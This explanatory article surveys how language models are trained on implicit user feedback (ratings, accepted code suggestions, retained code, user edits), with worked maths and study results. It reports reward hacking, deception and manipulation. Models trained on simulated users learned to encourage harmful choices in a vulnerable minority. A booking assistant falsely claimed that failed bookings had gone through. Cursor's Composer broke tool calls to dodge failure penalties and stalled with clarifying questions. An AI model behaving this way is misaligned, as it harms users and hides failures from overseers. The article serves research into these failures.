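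The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A model can therefore be a poor measure of quality even if it predicts a signal closely, as this one did with a correlation of 0.95.

The lack of paired answers doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a separate test on a public dataset, a reward model trained on single liked and disliked answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on pairs. Ratings of single answers, such as thumbs or hearts, can therefore train a model to rank answers well if the judgements behind them are sound.

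### Users who reward manipulation

An average can also hide a small group of users whom flattery harms. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

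Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly. Simple arithmetic shows why the majority gave no protection. Suppose that each user gives +1 to the kind of answer they like and −1 to the other kind:

- Sensible advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96.
- Encouragement for everyone earns −0.96.
- Encouragement for the 2% and sensible advice for the rest earns 1.

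If the model can tell the groups apart, it always earns the most reward by giving each group the responses that group rates highly. Self-selection could strengthen this incentive. If the 2% pressed the buttons ten times as often as other users, they would supply about 17% of the ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but backfired in one where a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, the assistant stopped making that claim but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity failed to detect the harmful behaviour of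 the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered it.

These results show that such targeting can happen, but not how often it does. The simulated users were far more consistent than real people, and their character was written into the prompt. The effect occurred even when the model wasn't told outright that a user was gullible, but a real chatbot would have to infer who is susceptible from what people happen to mention. Memory of past conversations would make that easier.

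### What the laboratories have said since

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, offer some updates to volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reports that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but doesn't specify whether thumbs ratings are still part of the reward. OpenAI also continued to track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, although the April update had done well on daily return in its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

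In January 2026, Anthropic published evidence from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could create "problematic incentives". They can't show that the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because nobody saw both.

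Ratings were lower when users had discovered the harm. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it and returned to the same conversation to say so. These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up was still above average, probably because most of them never found out it was false.

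## Accepted, rejected and retained code suggestions

Someone who believes a chatbot's false answer may never learn that it was false, but faulty code often fails when run. Programmers also react to nearly every code suggestion from an AI tool, because they have to accept it or carry on without it. The tool can log that choice at once and check later whether accepted code is still there.

Cursor and GitHub have described how they use such logs, and most of the results are the companies' own figures for their products. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). GitHub makes Copilot, an assistant that works inside other editors.

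### A reward for every suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

A programmer's next step is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the tool should sometimes show nothing. In 2022, Copilot used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold poor suggestions.

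Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

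The company chooses the threshold. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and users may weigh them differently. GitHub reports that some programmers thought its similar tool, next edit suggestions, made suggestions too often, while others wanted them at every opportunity.

### Learning from the current model's suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The policy is the model's set of probabilities: $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$, such as making a particular suggestion, when the code is in state $s$. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase the average reward $R$:

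$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Each accepted suggestion shifts the model's weights to make that suggestion more likely, and each rejected one shifts them to make it less likely, in proportion to the reward (0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection). If the model makes the same suggestion 100 times in similar situations and programmers accept 30, the shifts add up to 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5, and the suggestion becomes more common. If they accept 20, the total is −5 and it becomes rarer.

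The average on the right-hand side is over actions of the model in training, so the data have to be on-policy. After an update, the existing log contains reactions to the previous model. It may include thousands of reactions to a behavior the new model no longer shows and hardly any to the behavior that replaced it. A developer could reweight the old log, as search engines do with clicks, but this would add noise, as it does with clicks.

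Cursor avoids this by releasing each new version to users straight away. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step, though not all of them lead to a suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. GitHub reports similar figures from A/B tests of three versions of its next-edit model in 2025. The table's last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming all the percentages are relative changes.

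| Model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Tab's users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. That is a gain if the accepted suggestions were as useful as the old ones, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code. The old model's accept rate would have risen by 27% if it had only withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected.

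Training on acceptance also provides no feedback on suggestions the model withheld, because users can't accept or reject what they never see. If Tab wrongly learns to withhold suggestions in some situation, training can reveal the mistake only if Tab still occasionally makes one there. The method's randomness produces some of these suggestions, but they become rare as the model grows more confident.

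### What one keystroke reveals

If programmers accept a quarter of suggestions, one decision to accept or reject has an entropy of

$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

If programmers accept 25% of code suggestions, each decision to accept or reject one provides at most 0.81 bits of information. It provides much less about the quality of the code, because programmers also accept suggestions for being short or reject them for arriving at a bad moment. Suppose half of suggestions are good, and programmers accept 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The overall acceptance rate is still 25%, but each decision provides only 0.09 bits about whether the suggestion was good.

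Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends on more than the suggested code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and trained a small neural network to predict each decision before the suggestion appeared. The network was right 92.2% of the time on a balanced test set. The two most important predictors were the version of the code editor and how often the programmer had accepted suggestions in the past. Programmers also accepted suggestions more often when more time had passed since the previous one.

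If the network's errors are equally common in both directions, its prediction leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about each decision, compared with 1 bit when accepted and rejected suggestions are equally common and there is no prediction. A company that already knows the circumstances can therefore learn at most about 0.4 bits about the code from the programmer's decision. Some of the predictable part may still reflect the code's quality, since people who accept many suggestions may work on projects that suit the tool.

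Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, although newer versions generally came with newer models. Ranking models by raw acceptance could therefore mislead a developer into preferring the older ones.

Acceptance rates also vary with when people program. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, found that American users of Copilot accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference came mostly from who was programming and whether they usually programmed at that time. A company that released a new model on a Friday night and compared it with the previous few days might see an 11% relative increase in acceptance that the model didn't cause. An A/B test avoids this because both groups use the tool at the same times.

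Even so, acceptance data can compete with paid labels because there is so much of it. Copilot's users in that study saw an average of 22.5 suggestions per hour of active use. At 0.09 bits each, that is about 2 bits an hour, compared with the earlier estimate of 5 bits for a paid labeler who compares pairs of 500-word answers. Collecting the data costs nothing extra, but users spend attention reading and dismissing unwanted suggestions, and the model learns from those rejections when not to make a suggestion.

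### Does it help to wait?

A programmer may accept a suggestion at a glance and delete it a minute later, so retention should reflect a more considered judgement than acceptance does. To check this, Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people trying an early version of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs from about the same four weeks. The survey asked how far they agreed with 12 statements about their productivity, including one about finishing tasks faster with Copilot.

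The table shows what happened to accepted suggestions and how closely each measure correlated with people's average answers. For the correlations, each measure is the number of suggestions that passed its test divided by the number shown.

| Test | Accepted suggestions that passed | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100% | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 64% | 0.21 |
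| Unchanged after 2 minutes | 56% | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 5 minutes | 51% | 0.19 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 46% | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 76% | 0.22 |

More than half of accepted Copilot suggestions had changed within ten minutes, yet acceptance predicted developers' ratings of their own productivity better than any measure of retention. Ziegler and colleagues propose that a suggestion can be useful as a template to alter, and that people soon stop thinking of the code as Copilot's.

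This is only weak evidence against the idea that later signals are always better. The strongest correlation explains only 6% of the variation in people's answers. Enthusiasm for Copilot could also lead someone to accept more suggestions and report higher productivity, whether or not the code was good. The study compares different people, whereas a model in training has to learn which of its suggestions to the same person were better. Retention might be a good indicator of that even if it is a poor indicator of who feels productive.

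GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". GitHub now also tracks accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested code stays in the file. A newer model increased this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If it showed as many suggestions as the old model, the number of characters retained per accepted suggestion rose by about 7%.

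Ziegler and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half. Suppose programmers accept a certain suggestion 60% of the time, and everyone who accepts the first half also accepts the second. Those who accept get the same code as before but have to press the key twice. For every 100 original suggestions, the tool now shows 100 first halves and 60 second halves and gets 120 acceptances, so its acceptance rate rises from 60% to 75%. Under Tab's simplified reward, the average reward per original suggestion rises from 0.35 to 0.80.

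Counting characters, by contrast, encourages long suggestions. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced suggestions that were too long and padded with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Comments easily increase this kind of reward because they don't stop the program from working and programmers have little reason to delete them.

Finished code, the last signal to arrive, was poor training data for GitHub's next-edit model. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to a project. The trained model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than an untuned one. Pull requests show the changes that survived but leave out the intermediate steps, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right action was to do nothing. GitHub got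 better results with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions. Retention is therefore more useful for judging a suggestion the tool has recorded than as a substitute for recording it.

### Composer and its users' reactions

A programmer can ask a coding agent for a whole change, such as adding a login page, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Composer is Cursor's own model for this work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on people's reactions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

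Each training cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's use of the current version.
2. It turns their responses into rewards and updates the model's weights.
3. It tests the new version on a set of coding tasks, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and the model improves only if each update uses a large batch.

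Cursor judged the results by whether the agent's edits stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are small, though Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a negative reaction in 20% of engineers' follow-ups to a coding assistant. If Composer's users complained equally often, the 3.13% relative fall would mean about six fewer complaints per 1,000 follow-ups. An A/B test would need roughly 33,000 follow-ups in each group to detect a change that small, which a company of Cursor's size can easily collect but most researchers cannot.

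It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better code, since people may complain less just because they wait less. The two reactions also resemble the ones Cursor trains on, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. The model may have learned to avoid complaints in ways that don't help the user.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

To read a file or run a command, Cursor's Composer model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. During training, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

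Suppose, for illustration, that a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a broken call earns 0. A task with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 on average, so the model does better by breaking the call. The same is true whenever its chance of success is below half. In effect, the model had learned to keep likely failures out of the data by making broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

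The other trick, which was harder to spot, was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Composer learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking. Composer would have ended up making far fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the falling editing rate and changed the reward.

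Tab's simplified reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But if someone asks an agent to fix a bug and it does nothing, they still have the bug, so the reward should penalize the agent for doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with reward hacking among real users than in a simulation, because users trying to finish their work notice when it cheats. The argument has some merit, but complaints alone didn't correct either trick. People had to find and repair the fault in the reward, and in the second case they found it by tracking how often the model edited code. A company that trains on behaviour therefore needs to monitor actions that its reward doesn't score.

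### Feedback on hours of work

Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for several hours, which would make feedback "less frequent but also crisper" because users would judge a complete result. A programmer who asks for a login page cares whether the page works, so a verdict on the whole page should reflect what they want better than a reaction to one edit.

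But the user's verdict on the result gives little information about which step went wrong. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and the result works only if every step is right. The result will work 45% of the time, so the verdict provides nearly one bit of information about it. The verdict provides only 0.017 bits about any particular step, whereas checking that step directly would provide 0.14 bits.

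The Qwen Team tested several ways of training on stretches of work that had drawn negative reactions. Imitating all the work equally, its standard method, scored 41.8% on average across three sets of coding tasks. Ignoring the disliked stretches lowered the score to 37.2%, presumably because they also contained many good steps. Giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4%. A method that made disliked responses less likely, while limiting how much any one of them could influence training, worked better still, solving 28.1% of tasks on Alibaba's internal software engineering test, compared with 14.8% for the standard method.

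Cursor tried a more targeted remedy in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. The method inserts a written hint at the turn where the model went wrong, and trains the model to behave at that turn as it would have with the hint. Someone or something has to find the mistake first, and a user's verdict on four hours of work doesn't show where it is.

Delay also makes data stale. With a new version every five hours, if someone starts a task one morning and reviews it the next, the feedback concerns a model almost five versions old. If Cursor waited a week to see whether code survived, the model would be more than 30 versions old. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Cursor's Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare changes to the software around the model, where a delay does less harm. Slow signals may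 be better suited to comparison than to training, as a month of retention data was at Chai Research.

Delayed feedback is only clearer if people inspect the code they get back. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, using Cursor's data, that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month in 2026. Suppose half of an agent's changes are good, and programmers who read them keep 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Each decision provides 0.15 bits of information about quality. If 40% of changes are kept unread, that drops to 0.08 bits, and the retention rate rises from 70% to 82% with no improvement in the code. The company could avoid this by logging whether anyone opened each change and excluding the unopened ones.

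Acceptance by a second person is also a limited signal. In research cited by *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, each decision to accept or reject carries at most 0.64 bits of information. The paper calls it an open question whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality.

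By late 2026, checking agents' work had become a central difficulty. *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* (Yee, September 2026) reports that Cursor's agents now work for longer, and that A/B tests on real users remain crucial because test tasks don't reflect what people ask for. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the biggest bottleneck now that several agents can work in parallel.

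One response is to have another AI agent check the code. For large projects built from a written description, the Qwen Team's evaluator lists the requirements, runs its own tests and scores the result. Given up to four versions of the same project, its best set-up picked the version that did best on the original project's tests 67% of the time. This checking takes none of the user's time, but the 67% figure measures agreement with a test suite, and a program can pass the tests without doing what its user wanted.

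## User edits to a model's text

People who ask a model for an email or a summary often edit the draft before using it. They do this for their own benefit, like programmers who correct suggested code, and the tool can log both the draft and the edited version. Misra and colleagues point out that one edit contains three kinds of training signal, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

### One edit, three training signals

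Suppose a chatbot drafts the email "I am writing to inform you that our meeting has moved to Thursday." The user edits it to "Our meeting has moved to Thursday 14th."

The simplest way to learn from an edited email is imitation, which trains the model to produce the edited text without using the original draft. If $x$ is the request and $y'$ the edited text, training minimises $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. The loss is 6.9 when the model gives the edited text a probability of 1 in 1,000, and it falls to 4.6 when training raises that probability to 1 in 100.

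Preference learning uses both texts and assumes that the user prefers the edited email to the draft $y$. With direct preference optimisation, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before training, the predicted chance that the user prefers the edited email is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the edited email and halves that of the draft, the predicted chance rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

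The third signal is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The user deleted seven words and added one, so the distance is 8. Dividing by the draft's 13 words gives a normalised distance of 0.62. A developer can train a model to predict this normalised distance from the request and the draft, then use reinforcement learning to favour drafts with a low prediction. The distance measures how far the draft was from what the user wanted, but it doesn't show which words were wrong.

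If the user sends the draft unchanged, the edit distance is zero, and imitation learning treats the draft as a perfect example. The draft provides no signal for preference learning, because the original and final texts are identical and their terms in the loss cancel.

### From an edit to a preference

Direct preference optimisation assumes that people choose between two texts according to the Bradley–Terry model. A user who edits a draft never sees two texts side by side, so Misra and colleagues needed another assumption to justify the method. They call it the balance equation:

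$$\frac{q(y \to y')}{q(y' \to y)} = \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

Here $q(y \to y')$ is the probability that a user who receives $y$ turns it into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, which best combines low edit costs with staying close to the original model. If the ideal model would write the short email four times as often as the long one, a user who receives the long email must be four times as likely to turn it into the short one as a user who receives the short email is to turn it into the long one.

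A pair of texts can enter the log in two ways. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version is therefore

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, q(y \to y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, q(y \to y') + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, q(y' \to y)}$$

The ideal model's probability for a text is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{-c/\lambda}$, where $c$ is the text's expected edit cost. Substituting this and the balance equation makes the original model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

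$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\lambda}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with a higher reward for a lower edit cost. If users change, on average, 62% of the long email and 2% of the short one, dividing the difference by a $\lambda$ of 0.2 gives a reward gap of 3, and the short email should be the edited version in 95% of such pairs.

The balance equation ignores effort, which is a serious weakness. Deleting a paragraph takes a second, while writing one takes minutes. Suppose users like long and short emails equally but are five times as likely to cut a paragraph from a long email as to add one to a short email. If the model writes both kinds equally often, the log will contain five cuts for every addition, and preference training will make the model favor short emails even though users don't.

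### Edits that fix only part of a draft

A model trained to imitate edited text learns the flaws that users leave in. Someone in a hurry may delete the stiff opening of an email and leave three clumsy sentences, and the model learns to write those too.

Misra and colleagues measure this with $\gamma$, the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal text. They prove that editing reduces the distance between the model's writing and the ideal to at most $1-\gamma$ times its original value. Distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of texts. If a model starts at a distance of 0.8 and users have a 90% chance of producing the ideal text, imitating their edits brings it within 0.08. If the chance is only 10%, the distance could still be 0.72, however many edits the developer collects. The developer would then need seven rounds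 of retraining, each on edits to the model's latest drafts, to be sure of halving the distance.

Preference learning has no such limit because the edited text only has to be better than the draft. It does need a log varied enough to show how the texts a model might write compare with each other. Learning from edit cost doesn't rely on the balance equation, but the cost has to be simple enough to predict, and the original model must write good drafts reasonably often.

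In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed coactive learning, in which a user's edit only has to improve the draft. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended it to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They describe the quality of an edit by $\alpha$, the share of the gap between the draft and the best possible text that the edit closes. If the best possible email is worth 10, the draft 4 and the edited version 7, then $\alpha$ is 0.5.

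Their guarantee concerns regret, the average gap in reward between the best possible text and the model's draft. After $T$ edits,

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + L_T\right)$$

where $\xi_t$ is the amount by which edit $t$ falls short of the promised improvement and $L_T$ is the total loss of the algorithm that learns from the pairs. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and every edit keeps its promise, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Quadrupling the number of edits then halves it. If users remove a tenth of the shortfall instead of half, the developer needs 25 times as many edits for the same guarantee.

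The guarantee is weaker for a language model, because regret is certain to vanish only if $L_T$ grows more slowly than the number of edits. Nobody has proved that it does for large neural networks. Some regret also remains unless edits that make texts worse become rarer over time.

Tucker and colleagues tested the method with an expert model in place of the user. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of each draft, and even five tokens per summary were enough to improve the model being trained. In another, the expert supplied a whole new text that was better than the draft. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, both for the second version and for training on ordinary comparisons between two of the model's own drafts.

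| Task | Better texts from the expert | The same, with errors | Comparisons of two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

By late in training, over 35% of the supposed improvements to summaries and over 45% of those to assistant answers were worse than the draft. Encouragingly, these errors made so little difference.

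The advantage over comparisons is harder to interpret because every pair from the expert included text by a stronger writer, while the comparisons contained only the learner's own work. A user who writes better than the model provides the same benefit, but one who only deletes a sentence before pressing send may not.

### Simulated users with hidden tastes

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, took a different approach and left the model's weights alone. Their system, CIPHER, learns a written description of what the user likes:

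1. When the user edits a draft, a language model writes a short explanation of the changes, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. The system stores the explanation with a record of the document.
3. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones and merges their explanations into one.
4. It adds the result to the instructions for the next draft.

A user can read such a description and correct it, which isn't possible with a change to a network's weights.

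GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Giving the system the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. When the system learned a single description for all types of document, summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than with no learning, so a system that learns from edits has to identify when each preference applies.

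Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 summaries. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. However, they were editing to match a preference that the researchers had given them.

Misra and colleagues reused these tasks to compare their training methods. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, edited them as one of two simulated users. The thorough user fixed everything that conflicted with the hidden taste, and the partial user fixed a random part of it. The researchers collected 20,000 summary examples and 10,000 email examples from each user. They tested each trained model on 200 new documents with the thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

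| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice of model by bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation depended on thorough edits. It reduced the editing of summaries by 43% when the user had fixed everything and by less than 2% when the user had fixed only part. Preference learning did equally well on emails with either user, but on summaries with thorough edits it was worse than no training. Part of the reason may be that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions. They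 didn't test reinforcement learning on the amount of editing because their version of it is hard to implement.

The last row uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options is best. It chooses among the three trained models for each new document. After $t$ documents, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{average cost so far} - k\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has used that model and $k$ sets how much it explores. Suppose that after 20 emails, model A has averaged 0.40 over ten of them and model B has averaged 0.45 over four. With $k$ at 0.2, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.28, so B writes the next email. B looks slightly worse, but the algorithm has less evidence about it.

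Misra and colleagues favour the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case gap, never more than 0.159 behind the best method. But adding the two losses together was never more than 0.161 behind, a tie given the variation between runs, and its average cost over the four columns was lower (0.35 against 0.38). The bandit is more useful when a developer doesn't know whether new users resemble the old ones, because it can change its choice as their edits come in.

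These simulated users are also unrealistically diligent. They read every draft to the end and never skip an edit because it takes too much effort. Misra and colleagues list a study with people as future work.

### How much an edit reveals

An edit can hold far more information than a comparison, partly because it shows where the fault is. If a user replaces one word in a 200-word email, and any word was equally likely to be the problem, the position alone provides 7.6 bits. Choosing the new word from 1,000 plausible ones provides another 10. A comparison provides at most 1 bit and doesn't show which sentence decided the user's choice.

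Preference learning makes some use of where an edit occurs. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so if the draft and the edited version share their first 100 words, the probabilities of those words cancel in the loss. Training then acts only on the text from the first change onward. Two independent drafts usually differ from the first line, so the same loss acts on the whole text.

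How much an edit can reveal about a user's taste depends on how many tastes the user might have. In the summary task, GPT-4 had one of five tastes, so its edits could provide at most 2.3 bits about which one applied to a document, even if it rewrote every word. Repeated edits also add little, because by the tenth time a user deletes "I am writing to inform you", the developer already knows the user doesn't want it.

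Careless people reveal less through demonstrations than through comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the many uninformative options open to someone who carries out a whole task. In an invented example for text, a user favours one of four styles and could write any of 100 texts, one in each style and 96 in none of them. The text in the favoured style has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, and $\beta$ is again the user's reliability. The table compares writing a text freely with choosing between texts in two of the styles.

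| $\beta$ | Bits from writing a text | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.50 |

A careless writer nearly always produces one of the 96 texts that contain no information about style, and a comparison avoids this by leaving those texts out. A comparison is wasted, however, if neither text has the user's favoured style, which a careful writer would show at once. Editing falls somewhere between writing from scratch and comparing, because the draft narrows down what the user is likely to write.

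Reliability may also differ between the two kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people steer through a grid with slippery controls and also compare routes through it. The participants compared routes almost perfectly but steered less well, so estimating their reliability from data helped the system learn from their steering but not from their comparisons. Rewriting an email is harder than choosing between two drafts, so a developer should probably assume a lower reliability $\beta$ for edits.

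### Edits that add new facts

A model that imitates the change from "Thursday" to "Thursday 14th" learns to put in dates whether or not it knows them.

Real edits often add facts that the model couldn't have known. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical notes that clinicians had edited after an AI tool drafted them from conversations between clinicians and patients. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an addition or change that the tool's input didn't support. One of the researchers checked 20 of these cases and confirmed 80%, which suggests that about 46% of all the notes contained such an edit. With so few checks, the true figure could be from about a third to a half, or higher if the language model missed some cases. The edits may still be correct, since the clinicians may have examined the patient or seen a new test result.

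The researchers needed publishable data to test the effect of training on such edits, so they made partly artificial edits from public hospital records. Small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what clinicians had written. The table shows the effect of imitating the revised summaries.

| Model | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms | Factual accuracy (1 to 5) |
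|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The trained models sounded more like clinicians but also made more unsupported statements. A developer who measured only similarity to the edited texts would have concluded that the models had improved.

Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 find and reverse the unsupported edits before training. The models kept most of the improvement in overlap and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of a model trained on the raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, they found its summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

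Filtering adds some work to using edits as feedback. For one of the models, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether an edit was supported. To check its work, experts made 75 judgements about the edits' type, which took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. A company would need to check only a sample, but would have to repeat the checks for each new kind of document.

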